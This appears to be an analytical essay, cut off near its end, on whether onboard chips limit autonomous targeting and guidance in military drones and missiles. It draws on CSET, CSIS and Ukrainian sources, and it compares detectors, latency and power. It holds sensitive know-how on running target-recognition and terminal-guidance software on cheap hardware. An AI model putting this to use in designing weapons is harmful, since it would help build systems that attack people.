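# Do the speed and hardware of current chips limit autonomous AI control in military systems?

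## What autonomous control asks of a computer

In autonomous control, a machine's own computer turns sensor readings into movement without a person commanding each step. An autopilot holding an airliner's altitude does this, and so does a delivery drone that steers around a tree. Militaries want the same ability in drones, missiles and aircraft, partly because enemies jam the radio links people use to steer them. Whether a vehicle can have it depends partly on its onboard computer, which must be small and light, run on the vehicle's own power, and finish its work while the result is still useful. Some analysts think these computing constraints are the main limit on military autonomy in the near term. Others think that current chips are already good enough for narrow tasks, or that reliability, testing and institutions are harder obstacles.

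The term "AI control" covers jobs whose demands on a computer differ by five orders of magnitude or more, so it is difficult to judge between competing views on whether chips limit it without considering those jobs separately.

### The tasks and how often each must run

The fastest job is stabilising the vehicle. A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, does not stay level on its own, and a gust would soon tip it over if its motors ran at constant speed. So a gyroscope measures how fast the body is rotating, and several hundred times a second a short program compares that with the rotation it should have and adjusts the motors. The program only multiplies and adds a handful of numbers. Even with the filter that merges gyroscope, accelerometer and satellite-positioning data into one estimate of the drone's position and tilt, the computer performs perhaps a few million operations a second. A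 microcontroller, a single-chip computer costing a few dollars, has more than enough computing power for this. Stabilisation does not require a neural network, though researchers have also tried learned controllers, which are networks that turn sensor readings or state estimates into control commands.

Tracking and steering run slower, at tens of outputs a second. To follow a moving truck or land on a pad, the software needs the position of the truck or pad relative to the vehicle it is steering, and it corrects the path as that position changes. Faster updates would add little, because the vehicle's mass keeps it from changing course hundreds of times a second.

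Recognising objects in the camera image takes from a few to a few tens of outputs a second. Neural networks usually do this job, which sharply increases the computation needed. Recognition can run at a lower rate than steering because, once the network has found an object, a tracking program that needs less computation can follow it from frame to frame.

The computer also has to decide what the mission requires, such as which area to search next or whether to turn back because the battery is low. One decision every few seconds or minutes is usually enough. This is the slowest task but not necessarily the lightest, because the load on the chip is the rate of decisions multiplied by the computing each one takes. A short list of rules can handle a low battery. For less predictable situations, some developers hope to use general-purpose models, the large language and vision-language models that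 can handle many tasks they weren't built for. A single output from one of these can take more computing than many seconds of stabilisation.

The tasks are also nested. A mission decision sets a destination, steering turns the destination into a heading, and stabilisation turns the heading into motor speeds. A mission decision that comes a second late probably causes only a small detour, but the same delay in a stabilising command makes the drone crash.

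### One camera frame through the loop

Suppose a drone is following a truck with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The durations below are plausible round numbers for a small quadcopter.

The camera collects light for 5 milliseconds. Its sensor then reads out the pixels row by row and sends them to the processor, which takes another 15 milliseconds. The processor shrinks the image and runs the detection network on it. Running an already trained model like this is called inference. After 25 milliseconds, the network produces a box around the truck and a confidence score. Next, a state estimator combines the box with gyroscope data to estimate the truck's position and motion. The image is now about 45 milliseconds old and the drone has turned since it was taken, so the estimator has to use the drone's tilt at the moment of exposure rather than its current tilt. The controller then computes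 new motor speeds. The estimator and controller together take about 5 milliseconds. The motors and propellers have inertia, so they need about 40 milliseconds more to reach most of the new thrust.

That makes 90 milliseconds from light reaching the sensor to movement, of which inference took 25. An infinitely fast chip would reduce the total only to 65, because the remaining delay comes from parts of the system that a faster processor can't speed up. How much delay a vehicle can tolerate depends on its speed and how sharply it must turn.

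The 90 milliseconds are the loop's latency, the delay from a measurement to the action based on it. Throughput is the number of frames the system processes each second. Neither figure can be calculated from the other because the stages overlap, with the camera exposing the next frame while the network processes the current one. In the example, the network could process 40 frames a second, so the camera limits throughput to 30, even though each frame takes 90 milliseconds to have its effect. If an engineer puts the first half of the network's layers on one chip and the rest on another, the inference stage can process up to 80 frames a second, but its latency stays the same.

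Data-centre chips get much of their speed from a similar trade-off. They process many users' requests in one batch, which is of little help to a drone that has one camera and needs the result for the newest frame. A detector's frame rate, such as "60 frames a second", is therefore not enough to work out its usual delay or its longest one. The longest delay matters because a control loop that usually takes 25 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200 may fail when it takes 200.

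### Why the computer has to travel with the vehicle

Drones that send their video to a data centre for processing rely on a link that becomes a target in war, though the arrangement may be reasonable over a friendly city. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications, often cutting front-line units off from their headquarters. Russian forces have also blanketed areas with GPS jamming. A mobile data centre closer to the front could serve many drones, but every device that depends on it would lose its AI functions if an enemy destroyed it or cut it off, as Miller and Lohn (2023) point out in *Onboard AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

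Transmitting also reveals positions. CSIS cites the Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka to show how fast an enemy can find and destroy a command post that has revealed its position. A wireless link to a hub can also expose a soldier's location, and an enemy can intercept or manipulate the traffic.

Distance adds little delay unless the link runs through a geostationary satellite. A radio signal covers 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, but sending one through a satellite some 36,000 kilometres up takes about a quarter of a second each way. The round trip therefore takes about half a second, plus the remote computer's processing time. That is too slow for steering in a fast chase, but not for a mission decision. At any distance, the drone also has to compress its video, which takes time and loses detail, because uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames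 a second comes to about 1.5 gigabits per second. A drone flying low behind a hill may also have no line of sight to anyone.

Remote computing is still useful to armies. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but adds weight and limits range. CSIS favours a hybrid, with central decision-making and enough local autonomy to keep operating when the link fails. Onboard computing, which runs on the vehicle without a link to a remote computer, is most needed for the fast tasks.

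### Four figures that describe a chip

Manufacturers advertise chip speed in operations per second. The smallest version of YOLOv7, a family of object detectors from 2022, needs about 14 billion operations per image by its developers' count, or some 400 billion a second at 30 frames per second. The largest needs about 60 times as many, or 25 trillion a second. Engineers can reduce the load on the chip by storing numbers with fewer bits, though this may reduce accuracy.

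A computer needs enough memory to hold the model. The smallest version of YOLOv7 has about 6 million parameters, the numbers set during training. At one byte each, they take up about 6 megabytes, which fits easily in a phone's memory but exceeds the working memory of a typical microcontroller.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units. When it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. This rarely slows small detectors much, because they use each parameter many times on a single image. Large language models read most of their parameters for every fragment of a word, so bandwidth often limits their speed.

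The last figure is power. It determines how large a battery the system needs and also how much cooling, because every watt that goes into the chip comes out as heat.

The table gives the makers' published ratings, rounded. The microcontroller is STMicroelectronics' STM32H743, a common choice for drone flight controllers. The other four come from Nvidia. Its Jetson edge modules are small computers for running AI on a device, and its H100 is a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.

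| Device | Peak operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (STM32H743) | about 1 billion | 1 MB | no comparable rating | under 1 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano (8 GB) | 67 trillion | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin (64 GB) | 275 trillion | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 1,035 trillion | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |
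| Data-centre GPU (H100 SXM) | 3,958 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | up to 700 W |

The Nvidia figures are peak speeds for 8-bit operations, which real programs seldom reach. They also assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications in networks that engineers have prepared for it. Without the shortcut, the peak halves. Nvidia's headline figure for Thor, 2,070 trillion operations per second, counts 4-bit operations instead. The H100 dates from 2022, and later data-centre chips are faster and draw 1,000 watts or more.

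Subject to those cautions, the table shows that Thor has about a quarter of the H100's peak arithmetic speed for less than a fifth of the power. It has more memory than the H100 but only a twelfth of the memory bandwidth. The same imbalance appears within the Jetson series. From the Orin Nano to Thor, arithmetic speed grows fifteenfold while bandwidth grows less than threefold. A module can therefore come much closer to a data-centre chip on models limited by arithmetic than on models limited by memory bandwidth.

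Size, weight and power, the physical limits on what a platform can carry, cool and supply, determine which hardware in the table a vehicle can use. A quadcopter weighing about a kilogram draws between 100 and 200 watts to hover. An Orin Nano at full load would noticeably shorten its flight time, Thor could roughly double its power consumption, and an H100 would need several times what the rotors use. Miller and Lohn estimate that packaging can make a chip ten times heavier, and cooling and extra batteries add more weight. A fighter aircraft's generators supply tens of kilowatts, so heat and vibration may matter more than electricity. Harsh environments can also push designers towards older chips. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses re-engineered processors from the 1990s in its central computer because its electronics have to survive radiation.

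Models small enough to run on low-power chips can be less accurate. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest YOLOv7 object detectors. The largest reached about 57 percent mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for object detectors, but ran on GPUs too big and power-hungry for a small drone. The smallest could run on low-power chips but scored 38.7 percent. That is a significant loss, though it reflects the hardware and detectors of August 2023, two years before Thor went on sale. Moving a model on board does not always reduce performance this much. The same study found that Google's translation models for smartphones performed about as well as the versions in its data centres.

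### What makes a weapon autonomous in US policy

The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon contains no hardware figures. The definition is in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can stop an engagement but the weapon does not need that person's approval to begin one.

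A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks would count as a specific group, but a model of tank would not.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. A missile may stabilise itself, recognise objects and steer itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance) to a target that a human chose, and still count as semi-autonomous. It becomes autonomous when it selects its own target after launch (self-targeting). This legal label is a poor guide to what the onboard computer can do. Self-targeting need not take much computing. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters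 from the early 1990s, arguably met the definition. A weapon that is able to act alone may also fall outside the definition if a human still chooses the target. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

The definitions given here are those of January 2023, and the directive's wording may have changed since or may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis on 24 July, and in early December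 2026 it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued it.

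## The view that onboard hardware is the main limit

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone has to run its AI on the chip it carries. The most accurate models need far more computation than such a chip can deliver in time, so developers use smaller models, which make more mistakes. A weapon's mistake can lead to an attack on the wrong people, so commanders have good reason to keep a human in charge of targets. Engineers can improve a model through better training, but that doesn't give the drone more battery power. People who see hardware as the main limit therefore conclude that progress in military autonomy depends on better chips.

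Miller and Lohn make the most careful version of this argument in their 2023 study for CSET. They call processing speed the "primary factor" that constrains onboard AI, and also stress working memory. They also describe burdens that a chip's rating does not show. A drone may need one model to find objects and another to track them, and both share the chip with non-AI software. A designer can't simply plug a new processor into an existing airframe. A vehicle in service for many years may also keep its old chip while the models come to need more than it can provide.

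### What the CSET study compared

Miller and Lohn worked from published data, not flight tests. They chose devices that work in the air, in space and on the ground, and collected specifications for them and for some thirty chips and modules. They took the highest-scoring models from public benchmarks and looked up how many calculations each needs for one output. When the best model needed more computation than a device could supply, they estimated how much accuracy a smaller one would lose. Their figures stop at December 2022. They warn that developers publish very little about memory requirements, and that chip ratings are hard to compare because some chipmakers count floating-point operations while others count simpler integer ones.

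For small drones, the paper covers the Skydio 2+, a camera drone, and two attack drones, the Kargu-2 and the Lanius. The largest and smallest YOLOv7 detectors score about 57 and 39 percent on COCO, a standard test set of everyday photographs. The largest needs 843 billion calculations per image. Its developers ran it at 36 images a second on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU rated at 250 watts, which is more than a one-kilogram quadcopter uses to hover. The smallest has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the largest. The paper also compares the two on a news photograph of people and trucks, where the small model made more false detections and was often less confident about the correct ones.

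Larger drones can also have slow chips. Investigators who took apart captured Orlan-10s, medium-sized Russian reconnaissance drones, found a graphics processor designed in 2005 that performs 1.6 billion operations a second. At that rate, the smallest YOLOv7 model would take almost nine seconds to process an image.

The drone comparison is valid but limited, because it includes only the largest and smallest YOLOv7 models. The standard YOLOv7 scores 51.4 percent with 105 billion calculations per image, an eighth of what the largest needs. Miller and Lohn's hardware table lists the Jetson Orin Nano at 2.56 trillion floating-point operations a second, enough in theory to process about 24 images a second with the standard model. A drone able to carry that module would therefore have been about 5 points less accurate than with the largest model, rather than 18.

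### Satellites and cars

In 2020, the European Space Agency used a briefcase-sized satellite for the first deep-learning experiment in low Earth orbit. Its solar cells could not power an ordinary vision processor, so the engineers chose a low-power one. The network's only task was to recognise cloudy pictures so that the satellite need not transmit them, and it was right 96 percent of the time. Miller and Lohn concluded that the chip could not have run CoAtNet-7, one of the best image classifiers of 2022, because the model needs 2.6 trillion operations per image and the chip performs at most 1 trillion a second.

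That comparison sets operations per image against operations per second, so it implies a delay of at least 2.6 seconds per image. That would be too slow for a drone chase but probably harmless for a satellite sorting photographs. Memory is the better objection, because CoAtNet-7's 2.4 billion parameters take up 4.9 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the chip had 4 gigabytes. The paper's substitute model scored 86.9 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for CoAtNet-7. The appendix also lists a model that scores 90.2 percent with about an eighth of CoAtNet-7's calculations, and the paper acknowledges that this model might have run on the chip if it fit in memory.

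Power is limited even in electric cars, which carry some of the largest batteries in any consumer product. Regulations and industry standards require the computer to use a separate power supply from the battery that drives the wheels, so Tesla designed its self-driving chip for a 100-watt power budget. It installed two chips in each car so that either can take over if the other fails. In 2018 Tesla's head of AI said that bigger networks made more accurate predictions, but that the company could not put them in its cars "due to computational constraints".

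A car also has to process images from several cameras in real time, and faster models are less accurate. On the V100, the largest YOLOv7 model, which scores 57 percent, handles 36 images a second, the standard model 161, and the smallest 286. Miller and Lohn judged that Tesla's chip could not run the largest one at all, but the mismatch of units they had warned about seems to have misled them. Their table lists the chip at 600 billion floating-point operations a second, which is less than the 843 billion that one image needs. The same row gives 73.7 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the arithmetic that the chip's neural-network circuits perform. At that rate the chip could process at most about 87 images a second, shared among the cameras. Real programs fall well short of such ceilings, and 8-bit arithmetic can reduce accuracy, but these figures suggest only that the chip is too slow to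 run the model for several cameras at full rate, not that it cannot run it at all.

### The argument from Ukraine

Some coverage of drones in Ukraine also treats hardware as the main limit. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, published in October 2025, the reporter Kollen Post wrote that services such as ChatGPT do their heavy computing out of sight in distant data centres, while a drone most needs autonomy when it cannot reach one. He concluded that handing life-or-death decisions to a computer that a 10-inch drone can carry was still a long way off. The trade site DroneXL went further in *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which blamed the lack of full autonomy on hardware "rather than software limitations".

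Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, told Post that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving without making a product that a person can be sure of. His complaint was about trust in the result, and the people Post interviewed did not quite say that onboard hardware was the main limit. His example can also be read as a hardware argument, because if a car with 100 watts available for computing can't do it, a small drone has no chance. Tesla's own statement from 2018 gives that reading some support, but Tesla's trouble despite its larger computer suggests that a larger computer is not enough.

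Yaroslav Azhnyuk's remarks fit the thesis even less well. He runs The Fourth Law, which makes vision modules for attack drones at roughly $70 each. He told Post that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was not yet in sight. If so, there is already a computer that can run full autonomy and fit on a drone. The system still has to become cheap and dependable enough for very large numbers of drones. Price is a hardware limit of a kind, since Nvidia launched its Orin Nano Super kit at $249, several times the cost of one of Azhnyuk's modules.

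Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, whom Post also interviewed, raised a problem with the training data. Ukraine has collected a huge amount of drone footage, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it can tell a tank from a person, she said, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A faster chip cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. So the article is good evidence that Ukrainian developers did not expect full autonomy soon, but it does little to show that the chip was the reason.

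### Detectors and modules since 2022

Miller and Lohn expected the future of onboard AI to depend on whether chips improved faster than models grew. For object detectors, the chips improved and the models shrank. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), the smallest model's score on the COCO benchmark rose from about 34 percent with YOLOv5 to 37 with YOLOv8 and nearly 40 with YOLO11. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report 40.9 percent for the smallest YOLO26 model, which beats the smallest YOLOv7 with well under half the calculations. The largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5 percent, slightly more than the largest YOLOv7, with less than a quarter of the calculations.

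Some of the gain came from two changes to training, neither of which adds work for the chip on the drone. Jocher and colleagues first trained their models on another, larger set of images. They also changed the rule that matches predictions to objects during training, because under the old rule the models could learn nothing from the tiniest objects.

In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) introduced a rival family whose largest model reaches 60.1 percent. They trained thousands of variants of one network at the same time and picked those with the best accuracy for a given delay. They timed their models on the T4, a 70-watt data-centre GPU, not on a Jetson. The YOLO26 models take about 2.8 times as long on an Orin Nano as on a T4, and the largest takes about 1.1 times as long on the AGX Orin as on a T4. The two RF-DETR estimates in the table use those ratios. The measured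 Jetson times come from Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* and are for 16-bit arithmetic with the module at full power.

| Detector | COCO score (%) | Calculations per image | Time on Orin Nano | Time on AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, smallest (2022) | 38.7 | 14 billion | – | – |
| YOLOv7, largest (2022) | 56.8 | 843 billion | – | – |
| YOLO26, smallest (2026) | 40.9 | 5 billion | 4.6 ms | 2.6 ms |
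| YOLO26, second largest | 55.0 | 86 billion | 17.4 ms | 7.9 ms |
| YOLO26, largest | 57.5 | 194 billion | 32.6 ms | 13.5 ms |
| RF-DETR, largest (2025) | 60.1 | 438 billion | about 48 ms (estimate) | about 20 ms (estimate) |

A module that draws at most 25 watts can thus run a detector as accurate as the one that Miller and Lohn ruled out for small drones, at about 30 images a second. This closes the 18-point accuracy gap between the YOLOv7 model they thought small drones could run and the one they ruled out. At that frame rate, the Orin Nano scores 2.6 points below the best real-time detector in the table, and the AGX Orin can probably match that detector. The shortfall against the best detector of any speed that Miller and Lohn found, which scored 65.4 percent, has fallen from almost 27 points to 8.

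The timings also show how inaccurate a comparison based on rated speeds can be. The largest YOLO26 performs 194 billion calculations in 32.6 milliseconds, or about 6 trillion a second. That is more than twice the peak that the CSET table gives for the Orin Nano. Nvidia has since raised the module's clock speed with a software update, which explains part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from circuits built for neural networks, which the floating-point rating does not include.

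Other researchers got similar speeds. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a study of fruit detection, the second-smallest YOLO26 took about 6.2 milliseconds per image on the same module, compared with 7.2 in Ultralytics' test. The network took nearly five times as long on the same chip before the researchers compiled it with Nvidia's optimisation software and switched to 16-bit numbers. Processing each image used about 0.08 joules, on top of the 6 watts the module draws when idle. At 30 images a second, the module would use less than 9 watts, between 4 and 9 percent of the power a one-kilogram quadcopter uses to hover.

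### What the faster detectors leave unsolved

These numbers describe a detector running alone with the image already prepared. At 32.6 milliseconds, the largest YOLO26 takes nearly all of the 33 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame camera, and leaves the GPU almost no time to run a second model. The detector is also not always the slowest stage, as *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) notes of a system for measuring cucumbers on small computers. Heat is another problem. Robinson and colleagues found that GPUs slow themselves down as they overheat. To get repeatable timings, the researchers had to pause for 200 milliseconds between images, which a drone cannot do during a chase.

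Reducing a model's calculations does not reliably make it faster either. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026), a trimmed version of a small YOLOv5 ran only 7 percent faster on an AGX Orin in 16-bit arithmetic and no faster in one of the 8-bit set-ups. Using shorter numbers can also ruin a model's accuracy. When Robinson and colleagues naively converted the D-FINE detector to 16 bits, its score fell from 55 percent to 0.5, and they had to change its export code to fix the problem.

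The strongest remaining argument for the hardware view is that small objects take more computation to detect. From the air, a vehicle a kilometre away may cover only a few pixels. On small objects in COCO, the smallest RF-DETR model scores 25 percent and the largest 43, a gap of 18 points compared with 12 overall. Detecting small objects usually requires a higher-resolution image or extra network layers, and both slow processing. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes an aerial-image detector that uses such an extra layer. It processes 24 images a second on an Orin Nano at 11.4 watts. Its developers cite 20 a second as the usual minimum for flight below 30 kilometres an hour, so the margin is small even for a slow drone.

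That test is also hard to reconcile with the others. It gives 31 milliseconds for the smallest YOLOv10, which is about the same size as the YOLO26 model that Ultralytics timed at under 5 milliseconds. The module had a lower rating and older software at the time, but those differences hardly explain a factor of almost seven. If drone makers typically get the slower speed, the largest YOLO26 would process only four or five images a second. The fruit-detection study supports the faster figures, so they are the better guide to what the chip can do, though a particular drone may not reach them.

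For a narrow job, however, a large model's advantage may be smaller than its COCO score suggests. COCO tests 80 kinds of object, while a weapon may need to recognise five. Robinson and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on 100 specialised image sets. The medium-sized YOLOv8 beat the smallest by 12 points on COCO, but by 1.5 points across the specialised sets. The advantage of the largest RF-DETR over the smallest also shrank, from 12 points to between 5 and 6. Miller and Lohn had predicted that the gap between large and small models would survive such specialised training, and it did, but at less than half its size on COCO.

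All of this assumes a Jetson-class module, but many drones carry less powerful hardware. Even the smallest YOLO26 model would need more than three seconds per image on the Orlan-10's graphics processor. General-purpose models also need separate treatment because they use far more memory than any detector.

### The accuracy a user will accept

Miller and Lohn write that even if the largest YOLOv7 could run on a small drone, its accuracy might still be unacceptable, and that no open-source detector of the time was reliable enough for automatic targeting, with or without extra training. They also cite an experiment in which detectors lost 40 to 45 percent of their performance on more realistic pictures. This weakens the claim that hardware is the main limit, because if the best model is not accurate enough in a data centre, it will not be accurate enough on a drone. The hardware argument is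 strongest where a large model would be good enough and a small one is not, and that range has become much narrower for object detection since 2022.

They also concede in their conclusion that weight and power limit both sides, because enemies have to put their computers on drones too. They further concede that a country that cannot make or buy the best data-centre chips may still compete on the battlefield, where nobody can use such chips. The newer timings strengthen this second point, because a 25-watt module now does what required a 250-watt GPU in 2022.

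Miller and Lohn also acknowledge that some users will accept poorer performance. An army that wants almost no false detections may find the smallest YOLO26 useless for choosing targets, but an army firing into an area where it believes there are no civilians or friendly troops may accept the same model on the same chip.

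## The view that current chips are enough for narrow military tasks

A weapon needs only a model that is good enough for its task. Miller and Lohn estimated how much accuracy a drone loses when it can't run the best detector, which needs a data centre. But a drone following one truck that its pilot has already picked out doesn't need a detector that can identify 80 kinds of object. If a chip finishes that task in time, a faster chip adds little. By this standard, computers were already powerful enough for some military tasks more than forty years ago.

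### Automatic weapons on 1980s computers

The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. In its automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without a person approving the shot. This takes little computation because the radar supplies a short list of objects, each with a distance, a direction and a speed. If a missile is 1,500 metres away and approaching at 300 metres a second, and the gun's rounds average 1,000 metres a second, a round fired now will meet it in about 1.15 seconds, about 1,150 metres from the ship. This calculation takes a few arithmetic operations. The radar also tracks the outgoing rounds, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim.

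Patriot, a US Army air-defence system from the mid-1980s, also has an automatic mode. It tells aircraft from missiles largely by speed, height and flight path, again only a few numbers. It can classify them quickly and still get them wrong. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

Cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk navigated by using a radar altimeter to measure how the terrain rose and fell, then searching a stored map for a matching profile. Closer to the target, the computer compared camera pictures with stored images. If the map has 10,000 possible positions and the computer compares 50 heights at each, with three operations per height, one search takes 1.5 million operations. An early-1980s microprocessor could do that in a second or two. The microcontroller in a modern drone's autopilot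 would need about 1.5 milliseconds.

These tasks needed little computation because the surroundings were simple or because people had done much of the work in advance. Hardly anything except a missile flies towards a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. Analysts prepared the Tomahawk's maps before launch, and its targets did not move. The radars that Israel's Harpy attacked revealed their positions by transmitting.

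Recognising a target in camera footage of a battlefield is harder. Each frame has millions of pixels, and a tank may be under a net or next to a tractor. The older weapons show that a machine can select and attack a target with very little computing, but not that it can recognise one in a cluttered image. For that, developers also have to narrow the visual task.

### Small models in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run fast on cheap chips. Bondar described this approach in March 2025 in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The companies sell the result as a module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that performs one function, such as recognising targets or steering the final approach. The same module can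 go on many kinds of drone.

A specialised model can be small because it has less to learn. If it only receives pictures of vehicles from one type of camera at one range of heights, it needs no parameters for recognising cats or bicycles. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than one comprehensive model. This agrees with Robinson and colleagues' finding that a large detector's advantage shrinks on specialised image sets.

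Small datasets also make it easier to keep up with an enemy who changes equipment and camouflage. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone. Its stations cost around $500 each and, according to CSIS, have a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent.

Part of the work has moved from the drone to the people who prepare the data. Avengers' small datasets come from one large collection, which volunteers and private companies helped to label. Where real pictures are scarce, developers may have to generate synthetic ones. The Swedish company Scaleout has partnered with AI Verse to train models partly on synthetic data, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

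CSIS reports that the range of onboard recognition has grown under this approach from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But few drones had such functions at first. In 2024, Ukraine built about 2 million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Bondar wrote that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because AI had not developed far enough.

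### Following pixels and recognising a target

Ukrainian companies have developed terminal guidance further than any other narrow task. The software must keep tracking the target even if jamming cuts the link to the operator on the way.

The simplest way to track a target is to lock on to a patch of pixels. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the computer stores that patch of the image. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the most similar patch, much as the Tomahawk compared pictures of the ground. The Kyiv Independent likened the method to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. If the patch is 32 pixels square and the program tries 4,096 positions, each frame takes about 4 million pixel comparisons. At 30 frames a second and three operations per comparison, the total is under 400 million operations a second, which is within a microcontroller's rated speed.

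This method is weak because the stored patch contains no information about trucks in general. When the truck drives into shade, its pixels change, and a piece of sunlit road may match the patch better. A neural network trained on many pictures of vehicles can find the truck again because it responds to features that vehicles share in both sun and shade. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that this was among the biggest changes in his AI.

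Recognition needs much more computing than the patch search. At 30 frames a second, the smallest YOLO26 detector would perform about 150 billion calculations a second, some 400 times as many. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano does this easily, but The Fourth Law's module sells for well under half the price of Nvidia's kit, so it presumably runs on a weaker chip. The company told CSIS that it had optimised its networks for very cheap hardware. In the demonstration CSIS watched, one algorithm followed a moving truck, a second flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the outline of the target.

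### How often guided drones hit

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. CSIS also writes that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This is hardly separate evidence, because a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent.

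The interviewees' agreement is some evidence, but some of them sell the systems, and the study describes no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. The module also probably helps an average pilot much more than an expert. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap attack drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots.

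Some of the gain can come from features that do not need AI. VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when jamming interrupts the link, so that the drone can fly out of the jammed area. CSIS judged that this feature alone significantly raises the chance of success, and an ordinary autopilot chip can run it.

The main figure for TFL-1, The Fourth Law's module, comes from the company itself. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, but called the result preliminary. Elsewhere, the company has reported two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more cost, though Defence Matters noted that no independent test data had appeared. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that an early trial produced ten hits in ten launches. That is encouraging, but a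 drone with a true hit rate of 80 percent would also hit ten out of ten in about one of every nine such trials.

Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose brigade has flown drones with TFL-1 since March 2025, said in remarks quoted by dev.ua that it "really works", but he gave no hit rate. Combat records may not settle the matter either, because units have a reason to document hits but not misses. Soldiers earn extra reward points, which they can spend on equipment, for every confirmed strike with a TFL-1 drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

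The module could be a good purchase even if its maker has badly exaggerated its performance. DroneXL (2026) calculated from the maker's numbers that each successful strike becomes 40 to 70 percent cheaper. But if the module adds 10 percent to the price of a drone that hits 20 percent of the time, it pays for itself once the hit rate reaches 22 percent. Units have been buying it. By October 2026, dozens of them were using The Fourth Law's own drone with the module, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

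### Why the module's price varies

Published prices for The Fourth Law's modules range from about $50 to $300, mostly because they refer to two different products. Resilience Media reports that TFL-1 costs about $50 on the Brave1 Marketplace, where Ukrainian units order equipment. CSIS gives $50 to $100 for a module that includes a camera, and Azhnyuk's company was charging $70 in late 2025. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts the price at $100. The other product, a module for interceptors that target Shahed-type attack drones, costs $300, or about $800 with its camera, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*.

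The price of a complete drone supports the lower figures. The manufacturer Vyriy listed its 10-inch drone with TFL-1 at 18,500 hryvnias. Ukrainska Pravda converts this to $382, but the exchange rate elsewhere in its article gives $448, which DroneXL also reports. If the module adds a tenth to the cost, it accounts for about $40.

### Interceptors

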